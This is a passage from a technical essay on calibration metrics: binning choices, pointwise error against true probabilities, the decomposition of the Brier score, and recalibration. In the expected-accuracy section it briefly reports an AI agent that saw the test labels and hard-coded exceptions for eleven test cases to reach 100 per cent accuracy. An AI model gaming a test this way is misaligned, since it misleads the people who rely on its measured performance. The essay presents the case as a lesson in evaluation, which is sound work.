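Ten bins miss the error completely, because each contains one full wave. Twenty bins are enough to reveal it, but with 1,000 cases the noise is larger than the error. With 10,000 cases, 20 bins work well, but 100 are again too many. If C rose smoothly with S, a few bins would be enough, but the tester would need to know that beforehand.

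Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins can be used in a similar case, where the forecasts are for a continuous quantity instead of a class. With 5,000 outcomes and an error that has 50 waves and a size of 0.127, the best possible test can use up to 303 bins, or about 17 outcomes per bin, and still keep the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss to a total of 0.1. But a test only has to determine whether there is an error, and estimating its size accurately would require more outcomes per bin.

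Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) report in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* that there is no consensus on how many bins to use, and that most people use 10, 15 or 20. They also show that binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test labels. Within each bin the curve is a line parallel to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, at whatever height fits the labels best, and binned ECE is the curve's average distance from the diagonal. Using too few bins underfits, because the curve is too rigid to follow the true relation between S and C, while using too many overfits, because the curve follows random variation in the sample. They therefore suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which means fitting the curve on one part of the test set and checking it on another.

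In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. But it also depends on the distribution of the predictions and on the relation between S and C, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

The number of bins can strongly affect the measured error of a real model. Kumar and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier with 64.3 per cent accuracy, corrected its confidence with a standard method, and measured the remaining error on 25,000 pictures. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. They conclude that the usual number of bins had hidden at least half of the error. The rise alone would not prove this, because noise also inflates the estimate more as bins are added, unless one subtracts it. For evenly spread predictions on 25,000 pictures, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a root-mean-square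 gap of about 0.01 with 15 bins and 0.03 with 100.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues varied the number of bins more systematically. On synthetic data with 32,768 observations and known probabilities, the binned estimates changed widely with the number of bins, and no number was clearly the right one. They then examined a classifier's confidence in its top choice on the ImageNet training pictures. For single classes of 1,300 pictures each, such as night snakes, wild boars or sunglasses, even modest changes in the number of bins changed the estimates enormously. For all 1,281,167 pictures together, the estimates were fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins.

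The noise formula explains much of this contrast. With evenly spread predictions, 32 bins on 1,300 pictures would produce a binned ECE of about 0.05 by chance, while 1,024 bins on the full set would produce less than 0.01. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call binned measures "largely unusable" and recommend cumulative measures that need no bins. That judgment seems too strong for the full set, where they accept that binned values could be decent measures. But few test sets have a million cases, and anyone checking calibration for a single class or a small group of patients will have far fewer.

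### Where to put the boundaries

Bins can have equal width, or they can have equal mass, with the same number of test cases in each. The difference is large for models that are nearly always confident. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, equal-width bins put most of a typical network's predictions in the top bin, where errors can cancel, and leave the other bins almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates on all three image collections they studied, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where predictions are less concentrated.

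The advantage of equal-mass bins depends partly on squaring the gaps. In a squared measure, a bin with m of the n cases has weight m/n and an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/m for a perfect predictor. The product is p(1 − p)/n, so a bin with seven cases adds as much noise as a bin with 900 if p is the same. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts about 0.98 for 900 of 1,000 cases, and its other 100 predictions are spread evenly over the rest of the range. With 15 equal-width bins, 14 cover that sparse range, where p(1 − p) is mostly large, and chance alone produces a root-mean-square gap of about 0.05. With equal-mass bins, the gap is about 0.02. For ordinary binned ECE, which averages the absolute gaps, chance produces about 0.016 with either kind of bin. Equal-mass bins still divide the crowded region near 1, where a single wide bin could hide errors.

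Boundaries cause a different problem when a model uses only a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models stated their confidence in an answer on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Its binned ECE differed by up to about 13 per cent, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins, because a small shift in a boundary moves a large block of answers from one bin to another. With so few distinct values, one could avoid boundaries by grouping the answers by the exact number stated, as for Model A.

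### More than two classes

With K classes, a prediction is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. Lane distinguishes three meanings of "calibrated" here, which concern only the probability of the most likely class, the probability of each class separately, or the whole list at once. The first two reduce to two-class problems (is the top choice right, or does the input belong to class k?), so ordinary bins can be used, with the errors described above.

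Checking the whole list is more demanding. Suppose a model always gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in one of six equally common orders. When the order is ABC, BCA or CAB, the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, respectively. For the other three orders, they are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The top choice is right 60 per cent of the time on average, as predicted. Each class is also calibrated on its own. For instance, among the inputs where the model gives A a probability of 0.3, half have a true frequency of 0.35 and half 0.25. Yet none of the six lists is correct. This could matter to a doctor weighing an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis against the most likely one.

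Detecting such errors with bins requires grouping similar lists of probabilities, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of classes, K. The last probability in each list follows from the others, so only the first K − 1 need bins. If each of their ranges is divided into ten equal intervals, and combinations whose total would exceed one are excluded, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient "K + 8 choose 9".

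| Classes | Possible bins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 55 |
| 10 | 48,620 |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

With ten classes and 10,000 test cases, there are almost five bins for every case. If a bin has only one case, we are comparing a list of probabilities with a single label, which is the problem bins were meant to solve. Even with two classes, a calibrated model that predicts 0.7 would have an average gap of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) if every case had its own bin.

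Confident networks give one class nearly all the probability in most of their predictions, so a few bins hold most of the data and the rest have one case or none. Wider intervals would reduce the number of bins, but they would also group together probability lists that differ in ways that matter. Berta and colleagues note that dividing up the space of lists "scales poorly with the number of classes", and they replace the bins with a classifier that learns to predict the label from the list.

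## What changes when the true probability replaces the observed label?

A tester who knows Q can compare it directly with S on every input, without grouping inputs. This measures pointwise error, the distance between S and Q. The tester can also use Q to measure calibration error with less noise than labels allow, either by averaging Q instead of the labels in each bin, or by adding up Q over all inputs that share a prediction to calculate C exactly.

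### Comparing each prediction with its own target

Two simple measures of pointwise error are

mean absolute error = E|S − Q|

mean squared error = E(S − Q)².

A less obvious one is the KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler:

KL = E[ Q log(Q/S) + (1 − Q) log((1 − Q)/(1 − S)) ].

A term with Q = 0 or 1 − Q = 0 in front counts as zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To estimate any of these, a tester averages over a set of test inputs, and doesn't need their labels. Here are the results for Model A from the example with four kinds of input:

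| Kind of input | Q | S | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.116 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.087 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.067 |

So Model A has a mean absolute error of 0.15, although its calibration error is zero.

The KL divergence is useful because it equals the part of the log loss that better predictions could remove. To see this, take one input. Its label is 1 with probability Q, so the expected log loss of predicting S is

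−Q log S − (1 − Q) log(1 − S).

Predicting the truth would still cost

−Q log Q − (1 − Q) log(1 − Q).

Subtract the second line from the first and collect the logarithms:

Q (log Q − log S) + (1 − Q) (log(1 − Q) − log(1 − S)) = Q log(Q/S) + (1 − Q) log((1 − Q)/(1 − S)).

This is the KL divergence for that input, and averaging it over inputs gives the population value. It is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, the negative of the divergence is at most (S − Q) + ((1 − S) − (1 − Q)) = 0, and it equals zero only if S = Q. The expected log loss is 0.556 for Model A and 0.489 for the true probabilities, so the divergence is 0.067.

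Labels alone are enough to estimate the 0.556 but not the 0.489. For this reason Grefsrud and colleagues, who report both measures, call the log loss on a test set only a crude approximation of the part of the KL divergence that depends on the model.

The same subtraction works for every proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, it leaves the mean squared error, E(S − Q)². *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) adapts the general statement from Kull and Flach, and its simulations illustrate it. They use decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and make one prediction per leaf. A tree with five leaves had a Brier score of 0.212 and a mean squared error of 0.012. A tree with about 2,000 leaves, which had largely memorized its training labels, had a Brier score of 0.333 and a mean squared error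 of 0.134. The two measures differ by about 0.20 for both trees because the loss from predicting the true probabilities doesn't depend on the model.

### Expected and realized accuracy

Accuracy also has a version without labels. Realized accuracy is the share of test labels that a model names correctly. Expected accuracy replaces each label with its probability, so an input counts Q if the model names the positive class and 1 − Q if it names the negative one:

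expected accuracy = E[Q if the model says "positive", 1 − Q if it says "negative"]

Bayes accuracy = E[max(Q, 1 − Q)].

Bayes accuracy is one minus the Bayes error. Expected accuracy can't exceed it on any input, but realized accuracy can if enough of the observed labels happen to match the predictions.

In the easiest version of Dai and colleagues' secret-letter task, the predictor knows the secret letter. If that letter appears at the relevant position, the probability that the sender planted it is 26/27; otherwise it is zero. The best rule is therefore to predict "planted" whenever the letter matches. An AI agent found this rule from 50 examples and wrote a program that applies it. On 500 test cases, the program's expected accuracy was 98.1 per cent, equal to the Bayes accuracy, but its realized accuracy was 97.8 per cent because some matches were accidental.

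Another agent had access to the test labels. Its program used the same rule, but also contained a list of the eleven test cases with accidental matches, and said "not planted" for those. Its realized accuracy was 100 per cent. Each exception, however, lowers the expected accuracy on that case from 26/27 to 1/27, so eleven exceptions in 500 cases cost

11 × (25/27) / 500 ≈ 2.0 per cent.

The program's expected accuracy was therefore 96.2 per cent, compared with a Bayes accuracy of 98.2 per cent on those inputs. If the generator drew new labels for the same 500 cases, nearly all the exceptions would be mistakes.

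A large discrepancy between the two accuracies can also indicate a problem with the data. The densities that Grefsrud and colleagues give for their dataset A imply a Bayes accuracy of about 71 per cent, but they report an optimal accuracy of 73.8 per cent on their 5,000 validation points. Chance would typically move this figure by only about 0.6 percentage points. The gap is hard to explain by chance, so the data may not follow the stated densities exactly.

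Accuracy is a weak test of predicted probabilities, even when it is calculated exactly from the true probabilities. Model A predicts "positive" for a and b and "negative" for c and d, so its expected accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.75. This equals the Bayes accuracy, although all four of the model's probabilities are wrong.

### Which part of the sampling error disappears

Suppose now that the tester wants the calibration error and keeps the bins, but averages Q in each bin instead of the labels:

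binned value with Q = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |q̄_m − s̄_m|,

where q̄_m is the average of Q over the test inputs in bin m. This removes some of the chance variation but not all of it. The law of total variance separates the two parts. Among inputs with the same prediction,

Var(Y | S) = E[Q(1 − Q) | S] + Var(Q | S).

The term with Q(1 − Q) is the variance of a label when the input is fixed, so it disappears once the tester stops using labels. The term Var(Q | S) measures how much Q varies among inputs with the same S. It remains because a test set is still a random selection of inputs.

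When Model A predicts 0.7, half of the inputs have Q = 0.9 and half have Q = 0.5. The label part of the variance is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 and the input part is 0.2² = 0.04, which add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. As before, the expected gap in a bin with 100 cases is 0.8 × √(variance/100).

| | Prediction 0.7 | Prediction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from labels | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Variance from the choice of inputs | 0.04 | 0.01 |
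| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Expected gap with 100 labels | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Expected gap with 100 values of Q | 0.016 | 0.008 |

With 200 cases, 100 for each prediction, the expected binned value falls from about 0.034 with labels to about 0.012 with Q. The 0.012 remains because 100 inputs with a prediction of 0.7 may include, say, 55 of kind a and 45 of kind b, which gives an average Q of 0.72. If the tester enumerates all four kinds of input and weights them by their known frequencies, the average is exactly 0.7 and the binned value is zero. With labels, fixing the mix of inputs would only reduce the binned value from about 0.034 to about 0.032.

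Less noise also makes comparisons between models more reliable. Model B predicts 0.8 where Model A predicts 0.7. With 200 labeled cases, Model B gets the lower binned ECE about 11 per cent of the time. When Q replaces the labels, it does so only if at least 63 of the 100 inputs are of kind a, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of test sets.

The argument applies to losses as well. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) studies training one model on another's probabilities. It proves that, for a fixed predictor, weighting the loss of each possible label by its true probability gives the same result on average as using observed labels, and never has a higher variance. The variances are equal only if, on every input, all labels that can occur have the same loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the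 variance result follows directly from the law of total variance. The result is about training, but it also applies to a test loss, which is the same kind of average.

For Model A's log loss, labels account for 88 per cent of the variance. With 200 cases, the standard error is 0.034 with labels and 0.012 with Q. If the tester also subtracts the log loss of the truth on each input, which gives the average KL divergence, the standard error falls to 0.003. The subtraction removes most of the variation that arises because some inputs are harder to predict than others.

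Two problems with bins remain when Q replaces the labels. Errors of opposite sign in the same bin still cancel, even if the tester knows Q exactly. Very small bins are also still misleading, but for a different reason. With one input per bin, the binned value is the average of |Q − S|, which is the pointwise error and not the calibration error. For Model A, the binned value would be 0.15 with one input per bin and about 0.06 on average with four. With 100, it is the 0.012 calculated above. A tester who knows the exact probabilities therefore still needs many inputs in each bin to measure calibration, unless all inputs with the same prediction have the same Q.

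### Calculating C exactly

Sampling can be avoided altogether if the tester can work out which inputs receive a given prediction s and how common each of them is. Then

C(s) = (sum of P(x) · Q(x) over all x with prediction s) / (sum of P(x) over the same x),

where P(x) is the probability that the generator produces input x. For continuous inputs the sums become integrals.

Take dataset A of Grefsrud and colleagues, where the class depends on the distance r from the origin, and consider an invented model that predicts 0.7 for all points with r below 12 and 0.3 for the rest. Since P(x) · Q(x) is the density of positive inputs, the sum in the numerator is the share of all points that are both positive and closer than 12. The gamma distributions put 71.5 per cent of class 1 and 32.3 per cent of class 2 within that distance. With equally common classes,

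C(0.7) = 0.715 / (0.715 + 0.323) ≈ 0.689

C(0.3) = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.677) ≈ 0.296.

The gaps are 0.011 and 0.004, and the calibration error is about 0.008. An error this small would be hard to detect from labels, because chance alone would produce a binned ECE of about 0.016 on 1,000 labeled points.

This is easy because the model makes only two predictions. For models whose predictions rarely repeat, Dai and colleagues used bins and drew a million inputs for each setting, separate from the training and test data. They averaged the exact probabilities over these inputs without drawing any labels. To check how much the choice of inputs mattered, they compared the results with those from another 600,000 inputs. The largest difference in any of the calibration measures they checked was 0.00076. These reference values are estimates, but their error is small compared with the noise from a few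 thousand labels.

### Choices that remain

Knowing Q does not determine which measure of distance to use, and the choice can affect which model looks better.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean squared error | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| KL divergence | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The mean absolute error does not distinguish the models, because changing the prediction for a and b from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the error on a by as much as it increases the error on b. It can even favor a miscalibrated model. Suppose a model cannot distinguish four inputs, three with Q = 0.1 and one with Q = 0.9. Predicting the average, 0.3, gives a mean absolute error of 0.3, while predicting 0.1 gives 0.2. The squared error (0.12 against 0.16) and the KL divergence both favor the average. Mean absolute error is easy to understand, but it is not a good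 criterion for choosing between models that lack the information to predict Q exactly.

Squared error and KL divergence also disagree, mostly about small probabilities. A prediction of 0.55 for a truth of 0.5 has the same squared error as a prediction of 0.01 for a truth of 0.06, but the KL divergence is 0.005 for the first and 0.059 for the second. Which measure is more sensible depends on how the predictions are used. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a proper scoring rule can be constructed as the loss from the decisions someone would make by trusting the predictions, so different losses lead to different rules. A prediction of 0.01 for a truth of 0.06 would badly mislead a doctor who orders a further test whenever the risk exceeds 3 per cent, but it would not affect someone who acts only above 50 per cent.

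The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two probabilities. The version above puts the truth first and measures excess log loss. Swapping S and Q lowers the divergence from 0.059 to 0.033 for a truth of 0.06 and a prediction of 0.01. The reversed version is infinite whenever Q is 0 or 1 and the prediction is not, which would be awkward in the secret-letter task, where Q is often zero. The version with the truth first avoids this, but it becomes infinite if a model predicts 0 for something that can happen or 1 for something that might not.

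Dai and colleagues prevent infinite values by clipping predictions, raising any below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering any above 0.999 to 0.999. These limits are arbitrary and can affect the average. If Q is 0.76 and a model answers 0, the clipped divergence is about 4.7 nats, but it would be about 9.9 with a lower limit of one in a million. In a test of 300 cases, this single answer would add 0.016 to the average with the first limit and 0.033 with the second.

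In a comparison of 16 models, clipping changed 1,149 of 42,300 predictions, less than 3 per cent. But 731 of these came from one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and were 27 per cent of its answers. Clipping does little harm when the clipped prediction is right. For example, a prediction of 0 for a Q of 0 adds only 0.001 to the loss. When the prediction is wrong, the model's score depends heavily on the clipping limit. Results for a model with many clipped predictions are therefore more informative if they also include the score under a second limit or the squared error, which needs no clipping.

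All the formulas above weight inputs by how often the generator produces them, so errors on rare inputs can have little effect on the average. In dataset A, about 6 per cent of points lie beyond r = 30. A model that is exactly right up to that distance and wrong by 0.2 beyond it has a mean absolute error of about 0.013, which is better than that of a model that is wrong by 0.02 everywhere. Grefsrud and colleagues found that some methods scored worse at these distances without much effect on the overall average. They therefore calculated the measures separately for the distant points, and also examined predictions at distances of up to 1,000, where the generator almost never places a point. Q has a value even there, so a tester can use other weights, such as equal weight for every distance. Whether errors at a distance of 1,000 matter depends on what inputs the model will receive in use.

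### Keeping predictions and truths paired

Pointwise error measures compare the prediction for each input with the true probability for that input. Another option is to compare the whole collection of predictions with the collection of true probabilities, for example by plotting a histogram of each. This comparison ignores which prediction belongs to which input, so it can miss very large errors.

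Suppose two inputs have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a model predicts 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The true and predicted probabilities have identical histograms, so any distance between the histograms is zero. This includes the Wasserstein distance, which for two collections of equal size is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. The mean absolute pointwise error, however, is 0.8.

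Readers cannot always tell from a measure's name which comparison its users made. If the two classes are coded as 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of a single label is |S − Q|, and its average over inputs is the mean absolute error. Grefsrud and colleagues list a Wasserstein distance between the estimated distribution and the true frequencies, which could mean either this paired version or the unpaired one.

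"KL divergence" is ambiguous in the same way. Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend choosing models by their KL divergence from the true probabilities, but they calculate it between two 20-bin histograms, one of the predictions and one of the true probabilities. Their results show how much this differs from the paired version, which compares each prediction with its own true probability. In 100 repetitions of a simulation, they trained trees of different sizes and selected one by the histogram measure and another by mean squared error.

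| Tree selected by | Average number of leaves | KL divergence of histograms | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of histograms | 97 | 0.086 | 0.008 |
| Mean squared error | 30 | 0.300 | 0.003 |

The larger trees produced a more realistic spread of predictions, but their squared error was more than twice that of the smaller trees, so the smaller trees would be the better choice for a decision about a particular borrower or patient.

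The histogram measure favors larger trees because a model with limited information should make predictions that vary less than the true probabilities. Model A can't distinguish a from b, so predicting 0.7 for both minimizes its expected squared error and log loss. A model that randomly gave half of these inputs 0.9 and the other half 0.5 would match the histogram of their true probabilities, but its mean squared error on these inputs would be 0.08, twice that of Model A.

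## Does zero calibration error mean that the probabilities are right?

Zero calibration error does not mean that the probabilities are right. Model A has zero calibration error, yet its probabilities are wrong by 0.2 on half of its inputs and by 0.1 on the other half. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60 per cent of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20 per cent of the other half do, then 0.6 is the wrong probability for every person in the group.

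A model can have zero calibration error and the highest possible accuracy, and still predict the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model predicts 0.75 for inputs whose true probability is either 1 or 0.5, in equal numbers, and 0.25 for inputs whose true probability is either 0 or 0.5, also in equal numbers. The model is calibrated, and no classifier can be more accurate, because the model never predicts the less likely class. But every probability it predicts is off by 0.25.

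Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct similar examples, including one that resembles the last layer of a neural network. Such a layer computes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a prediction, so inputs with the same sum get the same prediction. If the true probabilities of those inputs differ but average to the prediction, the network is calibrated, and a reliability diagram shows nothing unusual.

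### Three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score does register such errors, and we can calculate how much they contribute. For two classes,

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The three terms on the right are what Kull and Flach call calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between the prediction and the calibrated value. Grouping loss arises when the model gives the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities. Irreducible loss is the loss that remains even if a model predicts Q exactly.

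The proof starts from the expected Brier score on a single input, which is (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q), as shown earlier. Averaging over inputs gives E(S − Q)² plus the irreducible loss, so only the squared distance between S and Q still has to be split. Write S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q) and square it:

(S − Q)² = (S − C)² + 2(S − C)(C − Q) + (C − Q)².

S and C are the same for all inputs that receive a given prediction, so the average of the middle term over those inputs is 2(S − C) times the average of C − Q. Since C is the average of Q over the same inputs, the average of C − Q is zero, and so is the average of the middle term. This holds for every prediction, which completes the proof.

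The grouping loss is therefore the variance of Q among inputs with the same prediction, averaged over predictions. In the example with four kinds of input, Q differs from C by 0.2 for a and b and by 0.1 for c and d, so the grouping loss is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.025. Both models have the same grouping loss because they group the inputs in the same way.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
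|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| Model B | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.190 |

Better predictions could remove 0.030 of Model B's loss. Five sixths of that is grouping loss, which no measure of calibration picks up.

Predictions and labels are enough to estimate the calibration loss and the sum of the grouping and irreducible losses, which equals E[C(1 − C)]. They cannot separate the grouping loss from the irreducible loss, because their joint distribution can be the same whether or not inputs that share a prediction have different true probabilities. If Q equalled C for every input, Model A's Brier score would still be 0.185, but all of it would be irreducible. Separating the two losses requires knowing Q or using the inputs themselves, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues do to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss of real networks.

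Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the decomposition for every proper scoring rule. The general proof relies on the fact that the expected loss of a fixed prediction is a straight line in the true probability. If the loss is ℓ(S, 1) for a positive label and ℓ(S, 0) for a negative one, the expected loss is

Q · ℓ(S, 1) + (1 − Q) · ℓ(S, 0).

Averaged over inputs with the same prediction, this loss equals the loss that S would have if every one of those inputs had true probability C. The calibration loss is the amount by which this average exceeds the average loss of predicting C. By the same reasoning, the average loss of predicting C exceeds that of predicting each input's Q by the grouping loss.

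For log loss, both excesses are KL divergences. Model A's log loss is 0 + 0.067 + 0.489 = 0.556, and Model B's is 0.014 + 0.067 + 0.489 = 0.570. In information-theoretic terms, the grouping loss here is the amount of information about the label that is in the input but not in the prediction.

### Calibration error as a lower limit

Absolute errors do not add up in this way. Models A and B have the same mean absolute pointwise error, 0.15, although Model A's calibration error is 0 and Model B's is 0.05. But there is an inequality. Among inputs with the same prediction, S − C is the average of S − Q, so Jensen's inequality applies here as it did to bins:

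|S − C| = |E(S − Q | S)| ≤ E(|S − Q| | S).

Averaging over all predictions gives

E|S − C| ≤ E|S − Q|.

Calibration error is never larger than the mean absolute pointwise error, because errors of opposite sign cancel when averaged over inputs that share a prediction. Binning cancels more of them by also averaging over different predictions in the same bin.

A calibration error of 0.1 means that the probabilities are off by at least 0.1 on average, but they can be far off even when the calibration error is zero. If a calibrated model predicts 0.7, the average pointwise error on those inputs can be anything from 0 to 0.42. It is 0 if the true probability Q is 0.7 for every one of them, and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if 70 per cent of them are certain to be positive and the rest are certain to be negative.

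The calibration error equals the mean absolute pointwise error when no prediction is too high for some of its inputs and too low for others. This condition always holds if inputs with the same prediction have the same true probability. For example, both errors are 0.114 in the generator with Q = σ(2U) and S = σ(4U).

Equality can also occur when a prediction lies outside the range of true probabilities. A model that predicts 0.95 for a and b is wrong by 0.05 and 0.45, or 0.25 on average, which is also its distance from C = 0.7. Squared errors would show that this model still mixes two kinds of input, because its mean squared error on them is 0.1025, of which 0.0625 is calibration loss and 0.04 is grouping loss.

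### Always predicting the base rate

In the four-kinds example, 45 per cent of all inputs are positive. A model that ignores its input and always predicts 0.45 is therefore calibrated. Its grouping loss is the full variance of Q, 0.0875, which brings its Brier score to 0.2475, and its mean absolute pointwise error is 0.25. Model B is much better on both measures, with 0.190 and 0.15, but a ranking by calibration error would put the constant prediction ahead of it. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, call calibration on its own a weak condition and use this constant predictor as their example.

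A classifier that uses its input to choose a class but reports the same confidence every time can pass the usual checks. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, then used that number as its confidence in its top choice for each of 40,000 other pictures. They compared this with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw class scores by a fixed number.

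| Confidence | Accuracy | Binned ECE | Log loss | Brier score (all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same number for every picture | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the lowest binned ECE, and the accuracy is unchanged because the classifier still predicts the same classes. The log loss more than doubles, but much of that increase depends on how Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 15 per cent among the other 999 classes. They split it evenly, so when the top choice is wrong, the correct class has a probability of only about 0.00015. The Brier score also gets worse, even though it is much less sensitive to tiny probabilities.

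Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides ECE and accuracy. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they recommend that new work on calibration always report a proper scoring rule too. This seems right, because either log loss or the Brier score would have exposed the constant confidence.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each prediction S with a corrected value g(S). The correction g is usually learned from labeled data not used in training. With unlimited data, the best correction is g(S) = C, which removes the calibration loss and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

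For Model B, the best correction changes 0.8 to 0.7 and leaves 0.2 alone. This turns Model B into Model A and lowers the Brier score from 0.190 to 0.185. The correction cannot go further because it depends only on the predicted probability, which is 0.8 for both a and b. In Kull and Flach's example with eight inputs, perfect recalibration lowers the two models' log losses from 0.717 and 0.684 to 0.628 for both. The true probabilities have a log loss of 0.520, so a grouping loss of 0.108 remains.

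If there is no grouping loss, recalibration can make every probability exactly right. Halving the log-odds of the overconfident predictions S = σ(4U) makes them equal to Q. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) studies when this is possible and finds that it helps if the model ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities. If the model also never gives the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities, each prediction corresponds to a single value of Q. A model with a large calibration error may therefore be easier to repair than a calibrated one that gives such inputs the same prediction.

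Reducing the grouping loss requires a model that distinguishes more inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested this on synthetic data with two features and known true probabilities. Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero but hardly changed the grouping loss. A model that used both features had a much lower grouping loss than a model that used one. Rounding the predictions to a few values raised the grouping loss, and this can happen even with a perfect model. If a model predicts all four values of Q correctly, averaging its predictions for a and b, and its predictions for c and d, produces Model A.

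Averaging two models can also reduce the grouping loss, but it sometimes makes calibration worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two calibrated models that each predict either 0.25 or 0.75, where all four combinations of predictions are equally common.

| First model | Second model | Average | True probability Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
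| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The average is not calibrated, because none of the inputs for which it predicts 0.25 are positive. Its calibration error is 0.125 and each model's is zero, so choosing among the three by calibration error would rule out the average, even though its probabilities are the best. Each model is off by 0.25 on every input, while the average has a mean error of 0.125 and a Brier score of 0.156 instead of 0.188. The average also has no grouping loss, so recalibration would make it exactly right.

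With limited data, recalibration can make predictions worse, because the correction is only an estimate of C. On German Credit, a data set about loan applicants, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63. The random forest's Brier score hardly changed, which suggests that most of the increase in log loss came from a few corrected predictions very close to 0 or 1.

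### Competing definitions of "calibrated"

Model A is calibrated in the usual sense, S = C. Grefsrud and colleagues would not call it "perfectly calibrated", because they reserve that term for S = Q. They are interested in scientific measurement, such as estimating the sex of a fish from its length and weight. A scientist with one particular fish wants the right probability for fish with those measurements, and other fish that receive the same prediction are irrelevant.

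Even so, Grefsrud and colleagues don't think that a model should always aim for perfect calibration. They call a model perfectly calibrated if it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over all possible training sets. Suppose that Q is 0.9 and a learner has seen ten labels for the same input. The formula (s + 1)/(N + 2), which starts from a flat prior, gives 10/12 = 0.83 on average, so it is biased toward one half. Grefsrud and colleagues consider such a bias desirable with so little data, because it protects against confident mistakes.

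Perez-Lebel and colleagues call it "a common confusion" to think that a calibrated classifier outputs the true probabilities. The mistake is to measure the distance between S and C and then draw conclusions about Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues blame ambiguous vocabulary, incorrect definitions in plain English, and a tacit assumption that C is close to Q. Their examples come from well-regarded works, including a textbook and an encyclopedia entry by Flach, who helped introduce the decomposition above. The entry defines calibration correctly but adds that a calibrated classifier approximates the true probability "in some sense". This criticism does not apply to Grefsrud and colleagues, who state their definition explicitly and distinguish it from what a test set can show.

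The names of the loss terms vary too. Tasche uses "calibration loss" for the whole squared distance between prediction and true probability, to show that it includes grouping loss, which is easy to overlook.

| Quantity | Value for Model B | Kull and Flach | Tasche |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(S − C)² | 0.005 | calibration loss | group-wise calibration loss |
| E(C − Q)² | 0.025 | grouping loss | grouping loss |
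| E(S − Q)² | 0.030 | epistemic loss | calibration loss |
| E[Q(1 − Q)] | 0.160 | irreducible loss | refinement loss |

Kull and Flach also use the term "refinement loss", but they define it as the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss, which is 0.185. Model B's "calibration loss" is therefore six times as large in one paper as in the other.

### Moderate and strong calibration in medicine

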